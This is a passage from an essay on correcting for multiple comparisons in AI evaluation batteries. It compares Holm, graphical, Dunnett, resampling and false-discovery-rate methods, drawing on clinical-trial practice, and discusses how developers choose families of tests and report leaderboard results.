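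Half of the allowance from refusals should go to misuse, which has already succeeded and left the graph, so the arrows need updating. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) sets out the rule. When comparison j succeeds, the weight w (the share of the 5%) of each remaining comparison l, and the fraction g that l would pass to another comparison h, become

w_l + w_j × g_jl  and  (g_lh + g_lj × g_jh) / (1 − g_lj × g_jl)

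After misuse is removed, the fraction of the refusals allowance that goes to coding is (0 + ½ × ½)/(1 − ½ × ½), or one third, and the remaining two thirds goes to maths. The limits for coding and maths both become 0.025. Coding passes, so its allowance goes to maths, which passes at the full 0.05.

With the graph, the team can declare all four improvements. With Holm, it could have declared only the one in misuse, because the p-value for coding, 0.018, is above Holm's second limit of 0.0167. But I chose these p-values to suit the graph. If the p-value for refusals had been 0.040, the team could have declared only the misuse improvement with the graph too.

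The result does not depend on the order in which a team works through the successes, and the procedure gives strong control. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) notes that graphs are often easier to explain to clinical teams than general closed tests. It also describes an extension to repeated interim analyses, which a platform battery would need.

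This works only if the team draws the graph before anyone sees the results. A team that chose the arrows afterwards could probably find a graph under which its favourite result passed. An earlier draft of the FDA guidance, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, warned that when analyses are chosen after a trial has failed, the choice "can be influenced by a desire for success."

### Dunnett's method for a shared control

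Bonferroni, Holm and the graphical procedures are valid under any dependence between the tests, so they have to allow for the worst case. In a battery with one shared control, the team partly knows how the comparisons are related. False positives in these comparisons tend to occur together, so Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be.

Charles Dunnett published a method for comparing several candidates with one control in 1955. Each comparison has a test statistic, the difference divided by its standard error. The method sets a critical value that the largest of these statistics, ignoring signs, will exceed only 5% of the time when no candidate differs from the control. If the groups are independent, equally large and equally variable, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variance in each comes from the control they share. For five candidates in large samples,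 the critical value is about 2.51, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single unadjusted test.

The difference is small. On the coding evaluation, a candidate would have to beat the released version by 5.6 points instead of 5.7. Bonferroni holds the actual FWER to about 4.2% here, below the allowed 5%. If the team applies Dunnett's method within each of the four evaluations and divides the 5% among them, the critical value is about 2.99, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni over all 20 comparisons. Enlarging the control group, as the √m rule recommends for uplift studies, shrinks the difference further because it lowers the correlation between comparisons. With √5 times as many people in the control group as in each arm, that correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.31.

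Dunnett's standard table also doesn't quite fit a battery in which all models answer the same items. The candidates' scores are then correlated with each other as well as with the control's, especially if the candidates are versions of one model. The correlation between comparisons may therefore be well above or below the 0.5 that the table assumes.

### Max-T and Romano–Wolf

A team with item-level scores can estimate this dependence from the data. The max-T method does it by resampling. On the coding evaluation it would go as follows:

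1. Compute the test statistic for each of the five candidates against the released version.
2. Subtract each candidate's average difference from its item differences, so that no candidate differs from the released version on average.
3. Draw 400 items at random with replacement, keeping all the models' scores on an item together, and recompute the five statistics.
4. Record the largest of the five, ignoring signs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

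The critical value is the value that the recorded maximum exceeded in only 5% of the draws. Each draw keeps the models' scores on an item together, so the draws reproduce the correlation between the models. If the five candidates gave identical answers, their test statistics would all be equal, and the critical value would fall to about 1.96, while the Bonferroni value would stay at 2.58.

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's 2005 version adds Holm's step-down idea. After the first round, the team removes the comparisons it found significant, takes the largest statistic among the rest in each draw, and tests again with the resulting lower critical value. It stops when a round produces no more significant comparisons. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young had earlier proposed a related method that shuffles the labels on the data instead of redrawing the items.

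The potential benefit is greatest when a team compares many similar systems. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00006 per pair, even though many pairs share a model or a prompt and all share the same items.

### How correction changes model rankings

Mandujano Reyes simulated comparisons of four equally good models and found that Bonferroni correction cut the share of runs with a false positive from 19.2% to 4.2%. A single overall test for any difference among the models gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs, which is within simulation error of the intended 5%. But an overall test gives only weak control. If one model is clearly worse than the others, the test will nearly always reject, and it then does not limit false positives in comparisons among the rest. Mandujano Reyes therefore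 recommends correcting the pairwise tests as well.

The same paper's real data show how little can separate a difference that passes correction from one that fails. The models are old and small, so their scores are useful only as an illustration. Five differences were significant before correction, and the same three passed both Bonferroni and Holm. The smallest gap to pass was 3.8 points (p = 0.003), and the largest to fail was 3.7 points (p = 0.009). Mandujano Reyes then reanalysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, which handles all six models together and accounts for the grouping of questions by subject. The p-value for the 3.8-point gap rose to 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 for 15 pairs. The gap would still have passed Holm, whose limit for the third-smallest of 15 p-values is 0.0038. I think this is a good reason to use Holm, and an even better reason to publish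 the adjusted p-values instead of only listing which differences passed.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library of the same name, applied Holm to a published ranking of nine models. The models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. They share a value because Holm never gives a comparison a smaller adjusted p-value than one that had a smaller unadjusted p-value.

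The main weakness is that only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas reconstructed a list of right and wrong answers for each model and treated the models as though they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test would have had smaller standard errors, so Chandrahas calls the count of three an upper bound.

Three may be a very loose upper bound on the number of gaps that fail, and the true number could easily be zero. A normal approximation from the published accuracies gives the three gaps unadjusted p-values between 0.015 and 0.03, so each would have been significant on its own. If two models' scores on individual questions correlated at only about 0.1, a paired test would probably make all three significant even after Holm's correction. In the coding example, candidate A and the released version correlate at almost 0.5. The size of the family mattered little, because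 the other 33 pairs passed so easily that Holm's correction held the last three to the same thresholds it would have used for the eight neighbouring pairs alone.

Neither reanalysis can show that the results removed by correction were false, since nobody knows the models' true scores.

### Which corrections hold in small evaluations

Simulations can answer that question because the person running them decides which differences are real. Arawjo tested the corrections while building evalstats, an open-source package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems on 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 repetitions per scenario. Power here means the share of runs in which the best system differed significantly from every other one, a demanding standard that partly explains the low figures.

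| Method | FWER, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | FWER, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

All six methods kept the average FWER below 5%, and the best had only about two percentage points more power than the simplest. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false, had power of 26.0% and 45.5%. So a team gains more power by controlling that share than by choosing a better method of controlling the FWER.

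Juliet Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by ruling out impossible combinations of true null hypotheses, which allows looser p-value limits. For example, if model A differs from model B, a third model C cannot equal both. This helps only when a team compares every pair of models. In the 20-comparison example, the team compares each candidate only with the released version, so any combination of true null hypotheses is possible and Shaffer's method reduces to Holm's.

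Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. Romano–Wolf's average family-wise error rate (FWER) was closer to 5%, but on these figures it found no more real differences than Shaffer, and on real benchmark data it found slightly fewer (14.3% against 15.1%). With ten items from real benchmarks, its FWER was 7.8%. Westfall–Young ran much more slowly, and its FWER reached 6.9% on pass/fail scores with 50 items. Holm can be checked with a calculator and seems a good default for most batteries.

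Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't fix an inaccurate interval method. Arawjo drew 20 support tickets at random from a set of 120 and compared eight prompts for sorting them. The prompt with the highest score was not the best one in 43% of draws. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, were computed for all 28 pairs of prompts. Even after a Šidák correction, which is closely related to Bonferroni, at least one interval excluded the true difference in about 90% of draws. With the same correction, a better interval method for paired pass/fail data reduced this to 0.6%. However, that method could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80. The 97% probably overstates the method's performance, since 80 tickets can cover two thirds of the set used to define the true differences.

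The resampling methods become unreliable when a system passes or fails almost every item. In Arawjo's worst scenario, the max-T intervals all contained their true differences in only 3% of runs, instead of the intended 95%. Arawjo advises against using Romano–Wolf for the whole set of comparisons if any system has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures.

Safety evaluations often produce scores like this. If the released version complies with 1% of 400 dangerous requests, it gives only four harmful answers. The team would then have to fall back on Holm or Bonferroni with an exact test for paired pass/fail data. Suppose a candidate gives the same four harmful answers and some new ones. Six new ones would be a significant regression at the unadjusted 5% level. Bonferroni with 20 comparisons would require ten, which would raise the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3.5%.

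## The case for judging each question on its own

After a Bonferroni correction over 20 comparisons, candidate A's 5-point lead on the coding test is no longer significant. If the developer had tested only candidate A, and only on coding, the same answers would have counted as a significant improvement. Opponents of adjustment find this absurd, because running a refusal test on candidate D does not make A worse at coding.

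### Why other tests should not matter

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits the clearest version of this objection to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In its first issue, Rothman (1990) pointed out that a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis "whether one or one billion are examined". More tests produce more errors in total, but each test is as reliable as before. He compared adjustment to taking out insurance against false positives in exchange for a higher chance of missing real effects.

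In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, Rothman also argues that routine adjustment makes chance the first explanation for anything a study finds, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. He adds that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

Rothman (2014) acknowledged in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* that the strength of this argument depends on what researchers are studying. If they studied random numbers, every significant result would be false and adjustment would make sense. Experiments on psychic phenomena may come close to that. Drugs usually do have physiological effects, so adjustment is harder to defend in drug studies. Rothman calls it absurd to trade false positives for false negatives without estimating how common and how harmful each would be.

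A developer can't dismiss false findings just because two versions of a model with different training almost certainly differ a little on everything. If version A were truly half a point better at coding than the released version, a 400-item test would rarely find a significant difference, and about a quarter of the significant results would wrongly favour the released version.

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, illustrated the objection with medical tests. Under a Bonferroni rule, a patient's red blood cell measurement could be classed as abnormally low on its own, but as normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count. A patient with a high level of an enzyme that indicates a heart attack could go untreated for the same reason. Perneger also expected routine adjustment to lead cynical researchers to publish one p-value at a time to avoid the penalty,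 and honest ones to waste money on studies of a single association.

In *Non-adjustment for multiple testing in multi-arm trials of distinct treatments*, Parker and Weir (2020) make the argument that applies most closely to a battery of AI evaluations. They discuss trials such as MS-SMART, which compared three different drugs with one placebo group. If three teams had tested the drugs in separate trials, nobody would have asked them to correct for one another's tests. Parker and Weir see no reason for a stricter standard just because the drugs share a protocol.

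They also question the value of controlling the FWER. Doing so limits the chance of wrongly concluding that at least one of the three drugs works, but a doctor has to prescribe a particular drug and so needs to know which one works.

Parker and Weir accept that some false positives are very harmful, for instance when a single trial will settle whether a drug reaches patients. In such cases they would repeat the study or set a stricter significance level for that drug. They report anecdotally that when a drug has only one pivotal trial, regulators usually look for significance at 0.25%, which corresponds to two independent trials that each succeed at 5%. This happens to equal the Bonferroni limit for 20 comparisons, but Parker and Weir would apply it to one important claim even if the trial had made no other comparison, and would not apply it to 20 unimportant ones.

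### Replies to the argument

Bonferroni and similar methods give strong control, so they allow a claim about each comparison separately. Plain Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false positives in the whole battery to 0.05. Part of Perneger's case rests on the mistaken claim that a Bonferroni adjustment can show that two groups differ somewhere, but not where, like a doctor who learns only that some of 20 laboratory tests are abnormal. Andrew Frane replied that this describes a single overall test.

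The comparison with separate trials is more persuasive, but it assumes that people will read the results separately. Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014) observe in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* that investigators usually report a multi-arm trial in one paper and often discuss the treatments relative to each other. The same is true of most tables of AI results. If one developer ran 20 studies and announced the best result, having separate protocols would not make that result more reliable. Whether somebody chooses among the results seems to matter more than the number of protocols.

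Perneger allowed several exceptions. Adjustment may help when researchers search for associations without a hypothesis, repeat a test in many subgroups, or look at a trial's results several times. He also accepted it when the question is whether there is any association at all. If researchers test 40 immune-system markers and none is really associated with a disease, the chance of at least one significant result is 87%. He compared this to giving a healthy person a set of laboratory tests at a general check-up.

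Looking through 20 comparisons for anything unusual is much like that check-up. But a developer who reruns the coding test on one candidate because users have complained about its code is like the doctor with a sick patient, and has a good argument for using the ordinary 5% level.

Perneger's account of the origins of adjustment also weakens his argument against using it in release decisions. He traced it to the theory that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1920s for repeated decisions, such as whether to ship a lot of 1,000 light bulbs after testing a sample. If a factory took 20 samples from each lot and rejected the lot when any one of them failed, it would reject far too many good lots, and a Bonferroni adjustment would correct this. Perneger objected that scientists use the theory to assess evidence, which it was never designed to do. But a developer who runs the same battery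 on every new version before deciding whether to release it is making repeated decisions much like the factory's.

### What makes a family

Most of the people in this debate agree that some tests need joint correction and others don't. *Practical guidelines for multiplicity adjustment in clinical trials* (Proschan and Waclawiw, 2000) approaches the question through examples involving several measures of a drug's effect, several treatments and repeated looks at the data. Nguyen and colleagues summarise its advice as saying that the need to adjust depends partly on how closely the hypotheses are related and on how many must succeed before the investigators can claim success.

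The most widely accepted reason to group tests is that they support one claim. Parker and Weir give the example of a trial with three doses of a drug and a placebo. If any dose beats the placebo, the investigators will conclude that the drug works, so the drug has three chances to succeed by luck. In *On the need to adjust for multiplicity in confirmatory clinical trials*, Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2019) state the general principle that researchers should correct for multiple tests when the tests give them several chances to claim that the same treatment works.

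The wording of a claim can therefore determine whether it needs a correction for multiple comparisons. "Candidate A is better at coding" names a candidate, and Parker and Weir would say that it depends only on A's own test. But a developer who releases A will probably give it a new version number and announce that the new version is better at coding. The developer would have made the same announcement if candidate C had won, and customers would never have known about the other four candidates, so this single claim had five chances to succeed.

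A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons. Suppose a developer will call a candidate better only if it improves significantly, at the 5% level, on all four evaluations. If the claim is false, at least one of the four null hypotheses is true, and the developer must reject that one to make the claim. The chance of doing so is at most 5%. However, if the four tests are independent and each has 80% power, a candidate that is better on all four will pass only 41% of the time.

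How closely the candidates are related also matters. Parker and Weir support adjustment for different doses of one drug and oppose it as a default for distinct drugs. Clinical trials tend to follow this distinction, though not very consistently. In *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, nine of 15 trials of related treatments made some allowance for multiple comparisons, compared with two of eight trials of distinct treatments. Another review, *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, found that most trials didn't adjust for multiple comparisons and 38% didn't mention the subject.

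Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different stages of one training run, are the closest thing in AI to doses of one drug, while models from five different companies are more like distinct drugs. A government institute that tested those five models against a common baseline and reported on each separately could reasonably follow Parker and Weir and not correct for multiple comparisons across the companies.

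The case for correcting across an AI battery also depends on whether a single decision-maker acts on all the results and how freely a team can choose what to report. Five companies that each decide about their own model make five decisions, while a developer who chooses one of five checkpoints makes only one. If a team has promised to publish every comparison, readers can judge the best result against the rest. If the team is free to publish only the results it likes, the family should include everything it could have reported, because readers can't make that judgment themselves.

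### What regulators advise

FDA's 2026 draft guidance on master protocols is mostly consistent with Parker and Weir's position. It generally does not recommend controlling the FWER across different drugs that share a control, or across different diseases in which a sponsor tests one drug. It treats these comparisons as distinct clinical objectives, which sponsors would normally study in independent trials without adjustment.

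FDA also argues that the expected number of false positives is the same whether one team runs all the tests or separate teams run one each. This is correct, but it isn't enough to justify skipping the correction, because it is equally true of 20 doses of one drug. FDA says it is generally important to control the error rate across comparisons of different doses, formulations or ways of giving a drug. It treats separate drugs differently because it judges that the doses pose closely related questions and the drugs do not.

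For each drug in its intended population, FDA still wants the FWER controlled across other sources of multiplicity, such as several measures of the drug's effect. An AI developer following this advice would have to decide whether two evaluations are more like two diseases or two measures of one effect. Coding and refusals seem more like two diseases, provided the developer makes a separate claim about each. But suppose a developer has one coding test made of textbook exercises and another made of real bug reports, and will announce better coding if either score rises. The two scores then measure one effect and belong in one family.

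Stallard and colleagues' 2019 proposal differs from the FDA's 2026 draft on basket trials. They would adjust across tumour types in a confirmatory trial, because each type gives the same drug another opportunity to succeed. They would not adjust across the arms of an umbrella trial in which each drug has its own group of patients. They would therefore correct the four evaluations of a candidate together if the trial were meant to confirm that the candidate is effective, while under the FDA draft the four would generally be separate questions.

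The FDA's position makes more sense for a team that reports each evaluation by name and draws no wider conclusion. Stallard and colleagues have the better argument when a developer wants to say that a candidate "improves on the released version" and will accept an improvement on any one of the four evaluations as proof.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter in general but has published less about platform trials. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its 2017 guideline requires FWER control in confirmatory trials, though it notes that it doesn't cover every situation with several treatment arms. The agency's 2022 Q&A on complex trials doesn't discuss at length whether, when and how to adjust in a platform trial. In one confidential case, the agency asked for FWER control across three sponsors' drugs that shared a control group. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded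 multi-arm trials* describes adjustment as an EMA requirement in some contexts. A sponsor seeking approval in both the US and Europe would be wise to plan for adjustment.

Neither agency wrote its advice for AI models, and neither approves them.

### Families in the 20-comparison example

Candidate A's coding result (p-value about 0.025) can belong to several families of tests, depending on who uses it and for what. The table gives the Bonferroni limit for each family, which is also the first limit in Holm's method.

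| Who is asking | Claim or decision | Tests in the family | Limit | Does A's coding result pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A, chosen before the battery, codes better | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Developer | Release whichever of the five candidates codes better | 5 | 0.01 | No |
| Regulator | A, chosen before the battery, improves on the released version somewhere | 4 | 0.0125 | No |
| Regulator | The same claim, but the developer chose A after seeing all the results | 20 | 0.0025 | No |
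| Leaderboard reader | Which of the six models differ in coding | 15 | 0.0033 | No |

The developer in the first row might have a good reason to single out A. Perhaps it was the only candidate trained on additional code, and the other four could be in the battery for reasons unrelated to coding. In that case Rothman, Perneger, and Parker and Weir all seem right, and a correction for 20 tests would only hide a result the developer set out to find.

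A regulator who sees only A's four results can't tell the third row from the fourth, because the rows differ in what the developer did before applying. The regulator therefore has to ask how many candidates there were and when the developer chose A, or else assume the worst.

The leaderboard reader's family has 15 comparisons, while the developer's has five, because a reader can use a ranking to compare every pair of the six models. Someone who already uses the released version and is considering switching to A could treat that one comparison as the whole family, but only if they became interested in A for some reason other than its position at the top of the table.

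### Variants that nobody sees

All of these families depend on the reader knowing how many candidates took part. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that readers lacked this information for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some developers could test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

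In the coding example, if a developer tested 27 candidates that were all exactly as good as the released version, the highest-scoring one would appear 3.1 points better on average under the same assumptions as before, up from 1.8 points with five candidates. An outsider who saw only the winner would judge it at the 5% level, while a Bonferroni correction for all 27 would set the threshold at about 0.19%. These point differences do not carry over directly to Chatbot Arena, where the noise comes from votes and shrinks as more people vote.

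The leaderboard's operators disputed the criticism, saying that they had openly announced testing before release and that every developer could use it. If one developer submits more variants than another, they argued, that does not mean the other is treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. They did say they would change how they select models for voting, which addressed a separate complaint that some developers' models appeared more often than others.

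Equal access would make the competition fairer but not the scores more accurate. If every developer tested 27 variants, every published score would be the best of 27. The operators could remove the part of the advantage due to luck by counting only votes cast after a developer had committed to a variant. A team with a private battery can do the same by retesting its winner on new items. If the operators also published the number of variants behind each score, readers could correct for it themselves.

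### Overlapping evaluations

Statisticians have proposed a compromise between full correction and no correction for trials in which patient groups overlap. Suppose a trial tests one drug in patients with marker 1 and another in patients with marker 2, and some patients have both. A false positive for the first drug exposes everyone with marker 1 to a useless treatment. Only patients with both markers face this risk from both tests. Controlling the FWER gives everyone the protection that patients with both markers need.

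Werner Brannath and colleagues therefore introduced the population-wise error rate (PWER), the average risk over all these patients. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *Multiple Type I Error Concepts for Clinical Trials with Overlapping Populations*, define it for two groups as

PWER = π₁ × P(false positive in test 1) + π₂ × P(false positive in test 2) + π₁₂ × P(false positive in either test)

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of patients who belong only to the first or only to the second group, and π₁₂ is the share who belong to both. If the groups don't overlap, a team can test each at the ordinary level. If they are identical, the PWER equals the FWER.

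AI evaluations can overlap in much the same way. Imagine that a coding evaluation and a misuse evaluation each have 400 items, and that 200 requests to write attack software appear in both. There are then 600 different items, a third of them only in the coding evaluation, a third only in the misuse evaluation, and a third in both. Luschei and Brannath work through an example with these proportions, in which the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.5. For one-sided tests at 2.5%, the critical values are:

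| Error rate held at 2.5% | Critical value |
|---|---|
| Each test separately | 1.96 |
| PWER | 2.06 |
| PWER within each group | about 2.11 |
| FWER | about 2.21 |

The correction is smaller than under the FWER because two thirds of the items are at risk from only one of the tests. But the average can also hide an increase in risk for some groups. Luschei and Brannath add a third group, which overlaps with neither of the others and makes up 75% of all patients. This lowers the critical value from 2.06 to 1.99 and raises the average risk for patients in the first group from 2.8% to 3.3%, although their treatment has not changed. In the AI example, a developer could lower the critical value for coding and misuse by adding 1,800 trivia questions.

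To prevent this, Luschei and Brannath propose holding the error rate at 2.5% within every group (third row of the table). A separate group is then tested at the ordinary level and doesn't affect the others. They also propose a stricter version that covers every combination of groups, which gives the same result when there are only two groups.

The analogy between patients and items is limited because a false finding doesn't harm a test question the way a useless drug harms a patient. The weights would make more sense if they reflected the people or uses that the items represent. Even then, weighting by frequency could be misleading for safety, because requests for attack software may be a tiny share of what users ask for and still account for most of the harm. Such weights would allow many errors where errors matter most to the developer.

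The PWER also doesn't help much with the five candidates. They all answer the same coding items, so if every coding user counts as exposed to all five claims, the groups are identical and the PWER within the coding evaluation equals the FWER.

### Registering the family in advance

Perneger asked whether a correction should count the tests in one paper, unpublished tests, or all the tests an investigator has run in a lifetime. Statistical theory doesn't answer this, but a team can make its choice much less suspect by writing it down before seeing any results. The choice may still be a bad one, but the team can't have picked the family of tests that makes a favourite result significant.

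The registered plan has to include a decision rule as well as a list of tests. In *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of the methodological literature on clinical trials, 21 of the 74 articles with guidance discussed fixing plans in advance. Some of them recommended specifying which outcomes, and how many, must improve before investigators call a treatment effective. An AI developer's rule could be "we will release a candidate if it improves on coding and is not worse on either safety evaluation". That rule is a much more natural basis for grouping the 20 comparisons into families than the list alone.

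Registration also addresses a less visible source of error, in which a team runs only one test but chooses it because of how the data looked. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) calls this a "garden of forking paths". If candidate A does badly on the 400 coding items but well on the Python questions among them, a team might sincerely decide that Python was what mattered. It would report one p-value, and a reader would see nothing to correct. If the plan had been registered, the reader could see that the team added the Python comparison later.

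A dishonest or merely optimistic team can still define its families of tests so that little correction applies. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists the freedom to choose the family among nine reasons why actual error rates differ from the stated 5%, since a correction applies only within a family. A developer could register 20 families of one test each and follow its plan exactly without correcting anything. Readers have to judge whether the registered families match the developer's later claims.

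Teams also depart from their plans. *Design, analysis and reporting of multi-arm trials* (2020) compared 32 trial protocols with the resulting publications. Three of the 20 trials that had planned to correct for multiple tests didn't do so, and four of the eight that had planned an overall test for any difference among the arms didn't use it. The sample was small, and statistical plans that the reviewers couldn't obtain may have justified some of the changes.

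AI developers face a temptation that medical investigators mostly don't, which is to register an analysis they chose after seeing the results. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and months of work, so a sponsor can hardly run it in secret before registering it. A developer can run the whole battery overnight, choose the families that give the best results, register them in the morning and run the battery again. With the same items and models, the second run would mostly reproduce the chance results of the first.

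An outside organisation could prevent this by keeping the items secret until the developer had registered its candidates and families, and by logging every run after that. If no outside organisation holds the items, the developer can still publish the unadjusted p-values of all the comparisons and the number of earlier runs. This is close to Perneger's recommendation to describe what was done and why. A regulator or a leaderboard reader could then apply the correction for their own family, though they would still have to trust the developer's count.

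## The case for limiting the share of false findings

Many batteries are searches for results that deserve a second look. A developer who screens five candidates for safety regressions will probably rerun anything suspicious on new items before acting on it, so a false alarm leads only to one extra run. Controlling the FWER in such a search means missing real findings to avoid even one false one. Supporters of the false discovery rate (FDR) would instead limit the share of reported findings that are false.

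Supporters of limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) also argue against making no correction at all. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, simulated series of 1,000 tests at the 5% level. When only 1% of the effects were real, uncorrected testing had an FDR of 65%. When at least 30% were real, the FDR was no higher than 5% even without correction. A team rarely knows beforehand how many real differences its battery contains, so it needs a method that becomes stricter when there are few.

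### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). For m tests and a target of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position i a limit of 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own limit.
4. Declare that result positive, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

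The table applies BH to the ten safety comparisons, two of which passed under Holm. The last column shows a more cautious version of BH, explained below.

| p-value | BH limit | BH-adjusted p-value | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0034 |
| 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.0051 |
| 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.0068 |
| 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.0085 |
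| 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.0102 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.171 | 0.0119 |
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.375 | 0.0137 |
| 0.52 | 0.045 | 0.578 | 0.0154 |
| 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.810 | 0.0171 |

Five results pass under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its limit. BH passes the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every smaller one. If the third p-value had been 0.016, above its limit of 0.015, it would still have passed because the fifth was within its own limit.

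The limits come from a simple estimate, which Robertson and colleagues use to explain the method. If a team declares a finding for every p-value up to s across m tests, true null hypotheses will produce at most m × s false positives on average. Dividing this by the number of findings gives an estimate of the share that are false. With s at 0.025, the ten tests would produce at most 0.25 false positives on average, or 5% of the five findings. Including the sixth result would raise s to 0.041 and the estimate to 0.41 out of six, or 6.8%.

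BH does not become stricter just because a battery grows. If half the results are positive, its p-value limit is about 0.025 whether the team runs ten tests or 1,000, while the Bonferroni limit would fall from 0.005 to 0.00005.

### Conditions on dependence

If the tests are independent, BH keeps the FDR at or below 5% × m₀/m, where m is the number of tests and m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses. With five true nulls among ten tests, the FDR is at most 2.5%.

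Comparisons with a shared control are not independent, but in 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. One-sided comparisons meet this condition if random error in the control's score moves all the estimates in the same direction. The proof does not cover two-sided tests in general, although BH has usually worked for them in simulations.

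Comparing every pair of models is more troublesome because some of the errors are negatively related. If model B does well by chance, the estimate of A minus B falls and the estimate of B minus C rises. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a version of BH that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides every BH limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 3.6 for 20.

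In the example, only the smallest p-value passes the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, so it yields fewer findings than Holm. Holm also controls the FDR under any dependence, because the FDR can never exceed the FWER. A team with ten tests and doubts about dependence should therefore use Holm. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version becomes useful in large families with many real effects. With 100 tests, its limit for the 50th-smallest p-value is 0.0048, compared with 0.00098 under Holm.

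### An average over many batteries

The FDR is an average, so the false share in any one list may be very different. Suppose that none of the ten safety differences is real and the tests are independent. In 95% of batteries, BH then declares no differences, and the false share is zero. In the other 5%, the team gets a list of one or more differences, all of them false. The false share therefore averages 5%, the level BH guarantees.

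BH also does not imply that each of the five findings in the table has a 95% chance of being real. The false share in a list of five must be a multiple of 20%, so it cannot be exactly 5%, and the finding with a p-value of 0.024 is more doubtful than the one with a p-value of 0.001.

A stricter alternative is to limit the false discovery exceedance (FDX), the chance that the false share of findings reaches a stated level, such as 10%. Robertson and colleagues consider this most useful when tests are few or strongly correlated, and both may be true of a battery with a shared control. But with ten tests, one false positive is always at least 10% of the findings, so limiting the chance of a 10% false share is the same as controlling the FWER. For a battery this small, limiting the FDX differs from controlling the FWER only if the team tolerates a larger false share.

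### How easy findings loosen the threshold

BH limits depend on the other results in the family, which can be dangerous when a team mixes safety tests with capability tests. In the table above, the safety result with a p-value of 0.041 fails. The next table shows the same result after the team adds capability comparisons to the family. "Clear" means the difference is real and has a tiny p-value.

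| Family | Limit for the 0.041 result | Safety results that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ten safety tests | 0.030 | 5 |
| Plus 10 clear capability differences | 0.040 | 5 |
| Plus 20 clear capability differences | 0.043 | 6 |
| Plus 20 capability tests with large p-values | 0.010 | 1 |

Adding k clear differences raises the limit for the doubtful result to 0.05 × (k + 6)/(k + 10), which approaches the uncorrected 0.05 as k grows, even though the evidence about safety is the same in every row.

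The overall FDR can be low even when every safety finding is false. Suppose a battery has 20 real and obvious capability differences, and ten independent safety tests with no real differences. The FDR for the whole family is only about 1.7%. But a single safety result now passes with a p-value as high as 0.035, so about 30% of such batteries will report at least one false safety difference.

A developer who wanted to claim better safeguards could exploit this deliberately by adding coding tests that every new version is sure to pass.

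In the last row, adding 20 evaluations on which nothing changes reduces the safety findings from five to one, so padding a battery can also hide regressions. The same padding would reduce Holm's safety findings from two to one. Clear capability differences, however, don't loosen Holm's limits for the safety tests. After the 20 clear results are declared significant, ten tests remain and the next limit is 0.05/10, the same as it would be without the capability tests.

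The remedy is to run BH separately on safety and capability, with families that the team fixes in advance. Five safety results then pass regardless of the coding scores. But the FDR for the two lists combined may be as high as 10%, because each list has its own 5% target. Halving each target would restore 5% overall but would cut the safety findings from five to two. Keeping 5% for each list seems better for a team that reports the lists separately and retests the safety leads.

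### FDR and FWER on the same AI data

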